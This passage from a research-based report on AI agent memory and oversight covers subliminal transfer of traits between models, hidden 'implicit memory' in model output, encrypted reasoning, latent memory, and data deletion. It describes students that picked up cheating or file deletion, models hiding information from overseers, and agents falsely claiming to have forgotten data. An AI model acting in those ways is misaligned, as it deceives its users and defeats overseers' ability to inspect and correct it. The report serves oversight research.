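The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. For example, numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano passed on a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not to Qwen2.5. The researchers also proved that if the teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student toward the teacher, which explains why the subject of the text matters so little.

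*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers a more detailed explanation. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher model's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, called a steering vector. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats, but also slightly changes which numbers it picks. A student model that learns to pick the same numbers learns much the same shift, so it talks about cats too. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. Another model represents cats by a different direction, so learning the same numbers does not teach it to talk about cats.

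Traits more complicated than a favourite animal can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a string of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's letter-counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another test, the teacher cheated at a computer chess game and then wrote lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

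The chess students were trained not only on the numbers but also on the probabilities that the teacher gave to its 32 most likely tokens at each step. An agent's stored text normally contains only the tokens the model chose. In the hardest test, where the teacher had learned an arbitrary mathematical function, the student learned part of the function when trained with the probabilities, but only the format of the answers when trained on the text alone.

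### Is it an artefact of one training method?

Many of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way to fine-tune a model (train it further on new examples) with fewer computing resources. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A 4,000 by 4,000 grid of weights has 16 million numbers, while a LoRA addition of rank 8 has 64,000. A higher rank lets training change the model in more ways, and full fine-tuning can change every weight.

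*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that transfer was strongest at medium LoRA ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues also saw transfer only with low-rank training. If the effect depended on LoRA, developers could avoid it by choosing another training method.

Later results contradict that conclusion. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) biased the teacher by changing its internal activity directly instead of giving it an instruction. This produced a stronger signal, and the bias reached students even with full fine-tuning. This method also worked on Llama and Phi models, where the original had failed.

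Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, then went back to the original method with a cat-loving teacher. They found two reasons for the earlier failures:

- **Learning rate:** This setting controls how far each training step moves the weights. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but low ranks need a higher one. With the best rate for each rank, the lowest ranks showed the strongest transfer.
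- **Amount of data:** With 25,800 examples, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student trained with rank-1 LoRA. With 500,000 examples, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly.

The examples had to be different from one another. At the higher ranks, students that went through the same 10,000 examples 40 times did not catch up with students that saw 25,800 different examples twice. A likely reason, which Feng and colleagues present as a hypothesis, is that a model with a lot of freedom can memorise a small set of lists. Memorising gets harder as the set grows, so it becomes easier to learn the one simple shift that explains all the lists.

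LoRA is therefore not necessary, though the effect still depends heavily on the training setup. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also confirmed the basic result on Qwen2.5-7B, with some differences in the size of the effect.

Nief and colleagues also found that the trait often appears only when the student's context resembles its training, and this finding still stands. In one test, they trained a student on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system message. The student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when that message was present, 12.9% with no system message, and 19.9% with a message saying it was ChatGPT. Feng and colleagues kept the default message in both training and testing, so their results do not show how well the trait carries over to other contexts. An overseer could miss the trait by testing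 a model under a different system message from the one it will use.

### When agents' records become training data

These results matter for agents because developers can train new models on old transcripts. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* tested this with a teacher agent that tended to delete files. The researchers trained a student only on the teacher's records of apparently safe tasks, after filtering out every explicit deletion keyword. In the strongest case, the student's deletion rate reached 100%, compared with a baseline of 5%.

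In a second test, the teacher preferred one command for changing file permissions over equivalent ones. Its students used that command first 30–55% of the time, against a baseline of 0–10%, so keyword filtering was not enough to keep the preference from passing to them. This result is less mysterious than the one with owls and numbers, because a record of an agent's actions may show its habits even without the keywords. A patient reader might have noticed the pattern.

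Summaries can also pass on a trait through training. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal transfer of animal preferences in eight new kinds of task, including summarising text. With summaries, a preference for whales transferred almost every time, but a preference for giraffes did not transfer at all.

Paraphrasing the data is not a reliable defence. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that student models still picked up traits from paraphrased data in many of its tests. Some students also changed when they trained on neutral data, so a shift in a model's preferences does not by itself prove that its training data contained a hidden trait.

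### Bias that spreads through messages

An agent's memory normally enters its context and leaves its weights unchanged. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hidden bias can spread this way, from one agent to the next through their messages. They gave the first of six agents a system message that had no apparent connection to a target animal but made the model more likely to name it. The other five had ordinary system messages. The agents passed messages along a chain, and the researchers asked each one about its favourite animal. They excluded the few conversations that mentioned the target animal.

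The bias weakened with each agent but did not disappear. When the target was a lion, the first agent named lions 427 times as often as the baseline, averaged over ten versions of the biasing text. The sixth agent named them 3.1 times as often. For eight of the ten animals tested, the sixth agent still named the target more often than the baseline did.

Random text of the same kind also raised the rate, so part of the increase came simply from having an odd conversation. The fairer comparison is between the biasing text and the random text, and that difference was statistically significant for nearly every animal in the first three agents but for only three of the ten animals in the sixth.

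The large multiples are also relative to a very low baseline. With the most effective text, the first agent named lions 1,386 times as often as the baseline, so the baseline rate must have been below 0.1%. The sixth agent named lions 9.4 times as often as the baseline, which is fewer than 1% of its answers.

A second test, with three agents, measured truthfulness on 684 multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. The researchers compared texts that made the first agent more truthful with texts that made it less truthful. The average difference in accuracy was 1.0 percentage point for the first agent and 0.4 points for the third. The conversation itself lowered accuracy more than the choice of text did. Accuracy was 78.7% with a neutral system message and no conversation, and 4 to 8 points lower after the agents had talked, whichever text they used.

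The experiment's setup also made it easier for the bias to spread, because the researchers searched for the most effective texts and told the first agent to pass on its preference. A reader would have noticed that the messages were strange but could not have predicted the change in favourite animal. The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Together with the yes-or-no answers about teaspoons and magnets that shifted a model's persona, the results show that apparently meaningless text in the context can change behaviour, but not that it often does so by accident.

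### When a model reads its own old output

An agent that returns to a project reads the code it left there, even if its harness has no memory feature. Model output also becomes input when a programmer pastes an assistant's old code into a new session, or when one assistant summarises an email that another drafted. Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Stateless Yet Not Forgetful*, call this reingestion. The text can return days later, through a different user, or to a different model.

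Most reingestion is harmless and useful, since people paste in old code so that the model can read it. The paper describes a risk it calls implicit memory, where a model hides information in its output and recovers it when it reads that output again. The code would then work normally but also carry a message the programmer could not see.

Implicit memory goes further than the leaked PINs because it requires the model both to hide information and to read it back. The PIN experiment required neither, and the researchers needed a separate calculation to recover the PIN from the model's numbers.

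Salem and colleagues divide implicit memory into two kinds. In the induced kind, someone deliberately sets up the behaviour through instructions or training, and they show that this works with current models. In the organic kind, a model starts doing it without being told to. They say that today's models do not do this, but argue that future training could encourage it if hidden notes helped a model succeed, for example on long tasks or when it repeatedly revises its own work.

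Implicit memory would be difficult to remove. Cleaning up or rewriting text destroys some hidden signals but not others, and heavy filtering can damage legitimate content. The model itself could reliably add hidden information but not delete it, because it cannot tell whether it is reading the latest version of a file or an old copy.

Reingestion matters for testing even without hidden messages. To see how an agent behaves with no history, an overseer needs a clean copy of its files as well as an empty memory and a new session.

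### How much does this matter for ordinary agent memory?

A hidden trace in an agent's memory can affect the agent only if several conditions hold. The text has to vary enough to carry the trace, and the trace has to survive any editing or summarising. The model that reads the text then has to respond to the trace strongly enough to change an action.

In agent memory, the same model often writes a note and later reads it, which favours transfer because traces are usually specific to one model. An upgrade would probably make old traces less effective. But the evidence for the last two hurdles is thin. The clearest results come from training or from text that researchers chose for its effect, and none of these experiments tested ordinary notes an agent wrote for itself.

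An operator could test this by having the mail assistant write many lists of reference numbers, half with the rule against outside email in its context and half without. She would then put each list into a fresh context without the rule, ask the assistant to send the contract to the external lawyer, and compare how often it did so between the two groups of lists.

An experiment would need about 15,000 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as a change from 10% to 11%. By comparison, compaction raised rule violations by 37 percentage points in Chen's larger test. For most operators, checking whether a summary has lost a rule is a much better use of time than looking for hidden traces in the wording.

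If a developer plans to train a model on the agent's transcripts, summaries or notes, reading and filtering the text is not enough. The developer also has to test the trained model. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising technique that identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model from its weights alone.

Tests of behaviour need varied questions. Feng and colleagues found that many student models answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal in one word, but still mentioned the teacher's favourite animal when answering everyday questions.

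## What can an overseer see in each channel?

An overseer can check an agent's stored text only if she has access to it, and her access depends on her role:

- The user gives the agent its tasks. She sees what the product shows her, such as messages, a memory page or a status line.
- The developer builds the agent and its harness. She can log every request she sends to the model and every response, and she controls her own stores.
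- The provider runs the model. Its servers process everything the model reads and writes, including reasoning and summaries that the developer receives only in encrypted form.

One company or person can fill several roles. Anthropic is both the provider and the developer of Claude Code. Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer fills all three roles and can read all of its text.

### The channels compared

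The table describes typical current agents, though products differ. In a removal test, the overseer runs the same step with and without an item and compares what the agent does.

| Channel | Who can read it | Record of writes | Record of reads | Removal test | What people typically miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message and instruction files | Developer and provider; the user can read files she wrote | Version history, if the files have one | The saved prompt | Easy | Text beyond a loading limit |
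| Transcript | Developer and provider; the user often sees part of it | The transcript itself | The saved prompt | Possible, but later turns may repeat the item | Patterns spread over many entries |
| Plain-text summary | Developer and provider; the user if the product shows it | Only if the harness keeps each version | The saved prompt | Swap it for the passages it replaced | Omissions |
| Encrypted compaction item | Provider | Its date and size | The saved request shows that the developer sent it | Swap the whole item; nobody outside the provider can remove one sentence | What it says and what it omits |
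| Retrieved memory | Developer; the user if there is a memory page | Often | Only if the harness logs searches | Easy | Memories that the search did not return |
| Reflection or lesson | Developer; sometimes the user | Often | The saved prompt or search log | Easy, but related lessons may remain | The evidence behind the lesson |
| Reasoning before an answer | Provider; the developer may get a summary, or the full text from some models | The response | Depends on the provider's rules for earlier turns | Limited | Influences the model does not mention |
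| Notes in a file | Anyone with access to the folder | File history, if there is one | Tool calls that open the file | Easy | Notes the agent never opened |
| Artefacts in the world | Anyone with access to the file, inbox or page | Tool calls | Tool calls | Needs a clean copy of the environment | That the artefact works as memory |
| Latent memory and weight updates | The numbers are available to whoever runs the model, but their meaning is not | Only if the designers built a log | No separate record, because they can affect every call | Restore an earlier version | Anything the overseer did not think to test |

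Many systems keep better records of what an agent stores than of what it later reads. *Memory in the Loop* (Khan and Lipizzi, 2026) tested a store that kept all 244 facts written to it. Every failure to recall a fact came from the agent's policy for reading the store. An overseer with only a log of writes would have seen nothing wrong. To find the problem, they would have needed a record of what the agent searched for and when it did not search.

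The simplest way to record what an agent reads is to save the complete prompt for each call. This takes more space than the transcript because each prompt repeats the earlier ones. If an agent adds 500 tokens at each of 300 steps, the final transcript has 150,000 tokens, but the 300 saved prompts total about 22.6 million. A harness can save most of that space by storing only what changed between calls.

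### Text that only the provider can read

Developers now see less of some models' reasoning by default. Claude Opus 4.6 and earlier models returned a summary unless developers turned it off. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, Claude 5 and later models leave the text field in reasoning blocks empty unless developers ask for a summary. No display setting returns the raw reasoning.

Each block still carries the full reasoning in encrypted form, which Anthropic's server decrypts to rebuild the model's prompt. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna describes looking for the reasoning in Claude Code's session logs and finding a 600-character signature but no text. McCanna reports that users need an enterprise agreement to get the full reasoning.

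Some Claude models also write progress updates between tool calls, telling the user what the agent found and what it will do next. If the developer asks for summaries, these updates arrive in the same format as summaries of reasoning. She can't tell them apart, so she could mistake a note to the user for a record of how the model reached its decision.

Encrypted compaction can hide much more than the reasoning behind one answer. OpenAI describes its compaction item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". The item can hold state and reasoning from the earlier conversation, along with the definitions of tools that the developer added partway through. The model may therefore still be able to call a tool that no longer appears in the readable part of the request.

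xAI's *Context Compaction* describes a similar item, which contains system messages, attached files, earlier reasoning and a condensed record of the conversation. It works only when the developer sends it back to xAI. She can see some statistics, and in xAI's sample response, 45 messages totalling 12,000 tokens go into an item that took 800 tokens to write. These figures don't tell her whether the mail assistant's rule against outside email survived. To find out, she could send the item back with a forbidden request and check whether the assistant refuses, using a fake mail tool.

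Both companies tell developers they can drop the older messages once they have the compaction item. The agent can continue without those messages, but an overseer should keep a copy, because they may be the only readable record of that part of the conversation.

Providers choose whether to hide this text. Moonshot AI returns the reasoning of its Kimi models in an ordinary text field, which developers pass back with the rest of the message. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that Anthropic encrypts reasoning to prevent distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's output without permission. It also notes that the encrypted blocks can contain private information. A developer who searches her logs for a customer's social security number won't find a copy that exists only in those blocks.

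The provider can use the full text for its own monitoring. miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* describes OpenAI's monitoring system for its internal coding agents. GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews sessions within 30 minutes of their end, with access to all the reasoning, messages, tool calls and results. The system covers about 99.9% of internal coding traffic.

### The cost of a readable summary

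A developer can write her own summaries instead of using the provider's compaction, but she may lose some of the model's reasoning. On the newest Claude models, the server checks that each reasoning block comes back with the same system message, tools and earlier messages the model had when it produced the block. If the developer has changed any of them, the request fails unless she has let the server drop the affected reasoning. The check applies to every account for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, and to accounts created since 31 August 2026 for four other models.

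Replacing old messages with a summary counts as a change. Anthropic says that if a developer uses her own summariser and keeps the latest turns word for word, the reasoning in those turns fails the check. Anthropic's on-demand compaction can keep that reasoning and lets her write the summary prompt.

OpenAI has deprecated custom instructions for compaction, and on models from version 6.2 onwards, using them can cause the server to drop later reasoning. A developer may therefore have to choose between telling the summariser to keep every rule and preserving the model's reasoning.

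Safety testers face the same choice. UK AISI's Inspect tool lets them use either ordinary summaries or the provider's own compaction. With an OpenAI model, using the provider's compaction makes the test more closely resemble a product that compacts this way, but the testers can't read the summary.

Users see what the developer decides to show them. Agent Client Protocol's *Session compaction*, part of a standard for connecting agents to programs such as code editors, has an optional field for a readable summary. The summary should be faithful to what the agent kept, but it leaves out internal instructions. If the developer omits the field, the user may see only that compaction started and finished.

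### When the log differs from the context

A saved request doesn't always match what the model read, because the provider can change it on the server. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes settings that clear old tool results or reasoning before the prompt reaches Claude. The developer's transcript could still contain a database result that was no longer in the context when Claude acted.

Switching models can also remove reasoning. When a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5, the server drops the reasoning from earlier turns without returning an error, because Opus 5.5 can't read Fable's blocks. OpenAI also omits reasoning when a conversation moves to a different model family. Within a family, a setting controls whether the model sees reasoning from earlier turns. GPT-5.6 models see it by default, unlike earlier models.

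A useful log includes the messages, the exact model, the context settings and any notice about dropped content. Each OpenAI response includes the setting applied to earlier reasoning. When a developer lets Anthropic's server drop reasoning that fails its check, the response lists the dropped blocks.

### How to replay a step without an item

Suppose the mail assistant has sent a contract draft to the external lawyer. Its context contained a memory that the user likes contracts sent promptly, and the developer wants to know whether that memory mattered. She can test it in five steps:

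1. Restore the exact context from just before the assistant sent the email, including the tools and settings.
2. Make a second copy without the memory. She can put neutral text of the same length in its place, so that the position of everything else stays the same.
3. Replace the mail tool with a fake one that records the email without sending it.
4. Run the same model many times on each copy.
5. Count how often it sends the draft to the lawyer, using a rule she wrote down before the test.

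In an illustrative example, the assistant sends the draft in 40 of 100 replays with the memory and 10 of 100 without it. The memory's influence is 40% − 10% = 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 41 points. With the same rates but only 20 replays of each kind, the interval would be about 5 to 55 points.

The test estimates how the memory changes the chance that the assistant sends the draft, but it doesn't prove that the memory caused any particular email. If the memory never prevents an email that the assistant would otherwise send, about 10 of the 40 emails would have gone out anyway, so the chance that the memory caused any one of the 40 is about 30/40, or 75%.

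The result also depends on where the replay starts. Suppose the assistant read the memory at step 5, wrote "I'll send the contract today" at step 6, and sent it at step 9. If the developer removes the memory just before step 9, the promise is still in the transcript, so the memory may seem to have no influence. Replaying from step 5 without the memory captures its full effect, since the model writes new messages from that point. This takes more work because the developer has to simulate every tool the assistant might use.

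Provider rules also complicate the test. On Claude models that check reasoning blocks, removing the memory from an earlier message invalidates the reasoning that followed it. If the server drops that reasoning only in the replays without the memory, the two groups differ in both memory and reasoning. The developer can avoid this by dropping the reasoning from both groups or restarting both from a point before the model wrote it. OpenAI's *Conversation state* also tells developers to preserve the history that produced any reasoning they send back.

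A developer might also want to reduce variation between runs by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's output is. The newest Claude models accept only the default temperature, so she has to rely on repeated runs.

### When two items say the same thing

Now suppose that the assistant's notes file also says "Send contracts the same day". The memory and the note have the same effect, and either one is enough. The developer runs 100 replays of each combination in another illustrative example:

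| Memory | Note | Replays in which the assistant sends the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 40 |
| Removed | Present | 40 |
| Present | Removed | 40 |
| Removed | Removed | 10 |

The two items carry the same information, so removing either one alone gives an influence of zero, although removing both lowers the rate by 30 points. This is a realistic problem for agents because they often keep the same fact in the transcript, a summary and a memory. Before testing an item, the overseer should search the whole context for other text with the same meaning and remove all of it together with the item.

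She could also start with neither item and add one at a time. In this example, adding either one raises the rate from 10% to 40%. But this method can miss items that only work together. One memory might identify Priya as the external lawyer, and another might contain an instruction to send Priya every new contract. Each could have no effect when added alone, while removing either from the full context could lower the rate by 30 points. Adding those two drops together would give 60 points, twice the memories' actual combined effect.

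### Dividing influence among many items

Context-attribution methods estimate how much each part of the context contributed to an output. A common approach removes many random sets of items and fits a simple formula to the results:

predicted rate = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₙxₙ

Each x is 1 if the item is present and 0 if it is missing, and each b is the item's estimated influence. Applied to all four rows of the table above, the formula gives the memory and the note 15 points each. It detects both items, but it predicts a rate of 17.5% with neither (the actual rate is 10%) and 47.5% with both (the actual rate is 40%). Adding influences can't accurately describe two items that duplicate each other.

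The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages an item's effect over every order in which the items could enter the context. It also gives each item 15 points here, and the items' values always add up to the difference between having all the items and having none. But calculating it exactly requires testing every combination of items. The table compares the number of replays needed for a context with 20 items, at 100 replays per combination.

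| Method | Replays |
|---|---|
| Remove one item at a time | 2,100, including 100 with the full context |
| Also remove every pair | 21,100 |
| Calculate exact Shapley values | About 105 million |

If each prompt has 20,000 tokens, even the first method processes 42 million tokens to explain one action. Developers can estimate Shapley values from random samples, which takes much less computation. They can also test whole groups of items and examine only the groups that matter.

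If the model exposes its token probabilities, the developer can calculate how probable the recorded action is with and without each item, instead of sampling repeatedly. This works best when the model acts without reasoning first. If it writes hidden reasoning, the probability of the action depends on text she can't see. With an open-weight model, she can also examine attention weights, which show how strongly the model draws on each earlier token. A high weight is a useful clue, but it doesn't show that the action would change if the token were missing.

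Asking the model which memory it used is cheaper still, but models often fail to mention what influenced them.

An attribution method's accuracy on single questions is a poor guide to its accuracy on agent runs. During a long run, removing one memory can change the agent's first search, the result it reads, and every later decision. The developer should check the method on her own agent. She can remove a new set of items, use the formula to predict how often the agent will take the action, and compare that with how often it does so in replays. If the prediction is wrong, she should not rely on the method's ranking of individual memories.

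### Memory that is not text

A sentence is easy to remove from an agent's memory when that memory is stored as text. Embeddings, caches, latent memories and updated weights consist of numbers, and inspecting them requires different tools.

An embedding is the least difficult case because a vector store usually keeps the original text beside it. An overseer can read the text, then repeat a search to see which memories it returns and in what order. If the text is missing, she can compare the embedding with those of known texts to find its likely subject. Researchers can also train a program to reconstruct text from embeddings, though this works best on short passages.

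A KV cache is worth inspecting only if the system has kept it but deleted the prompt. An overseer can then load the cache into the same model and ask the model to repeat the earlier text. This can recover some of the wording, but the model may omit or invent parts, and the overseer has no original to check the output against.

Latent memory stores information as vectors that the model learns to write and read, with no text version. Ke, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkFlow*, describe a system that condenses conversations with a user into ten vectors. It works in three stages:

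1. After each turn, the system condenses the model's internal activity into new vectors.
2. A gate decides how much of the new information to mix into the old vectors.
3. On the next turn, the system adjusts the vectors to suit the user's message and places them before it in the model's input.

The system also learns during use by predicting what the user will write next. If the prediction is poor, the gate closes to protect the memory from a bad update. Different vectors are meant to specialise in facts, emotions or preferences, but the model learns that division itself. If the system wrongly infers that a user is always in a hurry, there is no sentence the user can find and correct.

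An overseer could remove one of the ten vectors and see what changes, but each vector may hold many facts. She could also train a linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a chosen property from a model's internal numbers. A probe might show that the memory records whether a user is in a hurry, but it would not reveal a belief nobody thought to look for.

Weight updates are harder to separate into individual memories. The overseer can compare saved versions to see which numbers changed, but this doesn't directly show what the model learned. She can also test both versions on the same questions. If the system saves its weights after every session, she can restore an earlier version and measure the combined effect of everything learned since then, rather than the effect of a single fact.

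The risks depend on how a system writes its memory. Zhoubian and colleagues link drift and instability to updates made by training during use. When a model keeps updating a fixed-size internal state, the main risks are lost detail and interference between old and new information. Text summaries can fail in similar ways, but here an overseer has no readable summary to check, so it is harder to see what was lost.

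*MEMOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that manages text, internal activity and weights together. Each unit of memory carries a record of its source and version, and the system can convert text into changes to the weights. Its logs could show which text went into an update and when, but an overseer would still have to test the model to find out what it learned from that text.

In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi and colleagues argue against testing AI systems as if they stay the same after release. They note that memory features are already in wide use, while changing a model's weights after release is still a research topic. An overseer therefore has to repeat tests as an agent's memory changes.

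### Why developers might stop storing text

Rereading text memory takes a lot of compute because, in a standard transformer, the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the input's length. Doubling a prompt roughly quadruples that part of the work. A fixed set of vectors avoids this growth. ThinkFlow's ten vectors take up ten positions in the model's input however long the user's history is, while a 20,000-token history kept as text would take up 20,000.

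Text can also lose information. Ke and colleagues argue that written summaries leave out changes in mood, habits and preferences that the user never states. In their tests, ThinkFlow did better overall than several text-based systems, including MemGPT and Mem0, on three sets of long conversations. It also had the highest average accuracy among comparable methods on a test of personalised memory. They tested only two fairly small models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters. A stronger model might write better notes, which could narrow the gap.

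*An idea for avoiding neuralese architectures* illustrates the same argument with an analogy to a person with short-term memory loss. She could make slow progress on a maths problem by constantly writing down her thoughts and rereading them, but remembering them directly would be much easier. Latent memory could give a model a similar advantage, but an overseer would have no notes to read.

*Loss of Oversight* treats this as a serious risk. Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and examined memory design as one of five sources of evidence for oversight, alongside models' behaviour, reasoning, internal activity and training for honesty. According to Taylor's summary, current systems are easier to oversee because they store memories and communicate in text. Future systems might use vectors instead, or keep updating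 their weights between sessions, and either change could undermine oversight.

The report recommends that developers keep memory and reasoning in text where possible and keep logs detailed enough to reproduce and investigate worrying behaviour. It also recommends more research on methods that examine a model's internal activity. Some developers are starting to use simple probes in their products, but more advanced methods are not yet ready for most safety-critical uses.

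The experts disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will replace reasoning in text. According to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, developers do not routinely track many of the properties that oversight depends on, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed.

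## How can stored state be traced, corrected and deleted?

An overseer who finds a false or private item in an agent's memory also has to find its copies. Agents summarise, index and draw lessons from what users tell them, so a single sentence can end up in many places. In tests from 2026, agents usually failed to forget information when users asked them to.

### One message, many copies

Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant her new door code. That evening the assistant writes a summary of the day and a separate fact containing the code. A week later it uses the summary to write a profile entry. The paper's diagram shows a few more copies, including a lesson and an email.

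```
Message: "My new door code is 74200"
├── saved transcript and backups
├── embedding of the message
├── fact: "Alice's door code is 74200"
│   └── lesson: "Give couriers the code 74200"
│       └── email to a courier
└── summary of the day (also based on other messages)
    └── profile entry, written a week later
```

If s is the original message, a complete deletion has to cover:

s + everything derived from s, directly or through other items

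The summary also depends on Alice's other messages, so deleting it would lose unrelated information. Correcting a wrong code takes different work from deleting a private one:

| Copy | To correct the code | To delete the code |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Add a dated correction | Remove or redact the message |
| Embedding | Recompute it from the corrected text | Remove it from the search index |
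| Fact and lesson | Replace the code | Delete both |
| Summary and profile entry | Rewrite them with the new code | Rewrite them without the message |
| Backups | Reapply the correction after any restore | Delete them or make them unreadable |
| Email to the courier | Send a second email | Impossible, so Alice has to change her lock |

If Alice mentioned the code in a second message, that message has its own set of copies. The software may also keep text that the user thinks was deleted. Ameur and colleagues found that version 2.2.1 of Mem0 writes the old text into a history table when it deletes a memory.

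### Deleting only the original

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how much information remains after a deletion. They planted random strings, such as "XQ7-VIOLET-3829", in 50 chat histories. The agent condensed each session into key personal facts. The researchers then deleted the strings in several ways and questioned the agent to try to recover them. The table shows how many strings they recovered.

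| What the researchers deleted | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21% | 20% |
| The string in the original message | 21% | 22% |
| The string in the original and the summary | 0% | 0% |

Deleting only the original made no measurable difference, because the summary still contained the string. Rewriting the summary from the cleaned messages, cutting the affected text, and replacing the string with a redaction mark worked equally well.

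Random strings are easy to find and check for, but a medical condition could survive as a paraphrase that neither the deletion program nor the test would detect. The researchers also did not look for traces in embeddings or caches.

Summarising does leave less to delete. In a larger test with 500 histories, the researchers recovered 73% of the strings from Gemma when it stored the original messages and 29% when it stored key facts. Its accuracy on questions about the user fell only from 57% to 52%.

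### Asking an agent to forget

Most users will ask for deletions in the chat. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 135 such requests on six memory systems and on models that had the whole history in their context. Each conversation had a control version without the request, so a system earned no credit for forgetting something it had never stored.

To pass, an agent had to stop giving out the information, even in response to trick questions, and still remember unrelated facts. For most requests, it also had to learn a similar new fact. The best system passed 2 of 135 requests (1.5%), and most systems passed none.

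This standard is strict, but many systems also failed its simplest part. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 stopped revealing the information in response to only 8.5% of direct questions. Some systems cannot delete anything in response to a message, so they store "please forget my address" as another memory. Others deleted too much. LangMem, also with GPT-5.6 Luna, deleted facts that no request had mentioned, including a user's street address.

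Replacing a fact worked better than deleting one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But systems often gave the old value when asked trick questions, and none resisted more than 30.5% of them.

An agent's claim that it has deleted something is poor evidence that it has. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that current models fail to delete information even when they claim to have forgotten it. The paper's alternative, DellM, keeps a graph of which messages depend on which and uses it to decide what to remove.

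### Six questions about every stored item

In their survey of always-on agents, Ding and colleagues argue that an operator should be able to answer six questions about anything an agent stores. The last column gives the answers for the mail assistant's rule against outside email.

| Property | Question | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what allows this item to influence an action? | A company director |
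| Scope | Which users, tasks, tools and times does it apply to? | All company email |
| Mutability | Can it change, expire or be locked? | Only a director can change it |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, when, and what has changed since? | A message of 3 March, copied word for word |
| Recoverability | Can the operator undo what it led to? | Yes, by sending an email it wrongly blocked |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | A policy |

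The survey coded 435 works by the stages of memory they cover. Retrieval came up in 269 and writing in 200, but forgetting in only 66 and rollback (undoing the effects of a bad item) in 27. None reported how often recovery succeeded after memory went wrong, or what resources it took. Authority was the least studied of the six properties, with 72 works.

These counts depend on which papers the researchers found and how they labelled them. But most of their search rounds targeted governance, deletion and rollback, so the shortage is unlikely to be due to the researchers overlooking those subjects.

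The survey also names five invariants, which are rules that should hold whenever an agent's stored state changes. Each has a simple violation:

- **Authority monotonicity:** An item can influence an action only under a permission that is still in force. *Violation:* the assistant opens a folder using access that a director withdrew last week.
- **Scope non-expansion:** An item never silently applies to more people or tasks than before. *Violation:* one user's wish to skip proofreading affects a colleague's email.
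- **Deletion propagation:** A deletion reaches every derived copy. *Violation:* Alice deletes her message, but the profile entry still contains her door code.
- **Provenance preservation:** A shortened item keeps enough of its history for someone to check it. *Violation:* "Dana thinks about £40,000" becomes "Contract value: £40,000".
- **Rollback traceability:** Every action has a link to the items behind it. *Violation:* the assistant pays an invoice using false bank details, and nobody can find what else it did with them.

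### The AOEP-v0 pilot

Ding and colleagues turned these rules into a small test called the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, or AOEP-v0. It sends a memory system a series of events, such as a restart, a repeated write, a withdrawn permission or a deletion request. It then asks neutral questions and checks the answers with fixed rules rather than a judge model.

The test gives one score for duties the system must carry out, such as recording a deletion or blocking a task whose permission has expired, and another for leak checks. The scores are separate because a system with no memory can't leak anything. The pilot used nine scenarios.

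| System | Duties met, out of 15 | Leak checks passed, out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference program that follows the protocol's rules | 15 | 41 |
| No memory | 0 | 41 |
| Three systems that stored the event text | 7 | 40 |
| A copy of Mem0's design | 4 | 38 |
| Mem0 | 3 | 36 |

The three text systems got the same score, although one of them put every event in the model's context. They could usually detect that someone had deleted a value, but could not identify which version of a permission was current, flag a conflict between two people, or log a rollback. Mem0 did worse, probably because it reduced each event to a short fact and lost the permission and source.

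The pilot could not show whether these systems need a new design or only a few extra fields. Ding and colleagues propose adding a permission version, a deletion record and a trust level to an extracted-fact store and rerunning the test, but they had not done so. The models that read the memories were also small (3 to 8 billion parameters). The reference program was built to follow the same rules the test checks, so its perfect score shows only that a system can pass. The pilot also did not measure how long a recovery takes or whether it repeats a payment.

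### Recording where a memory came from

An operator can find derived copies much more easily if the harness records each copy's sources when it writes the copy. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends storing the source type, the date, the author, the supporting evidence, how the text was changed, the confidence level and the update history.

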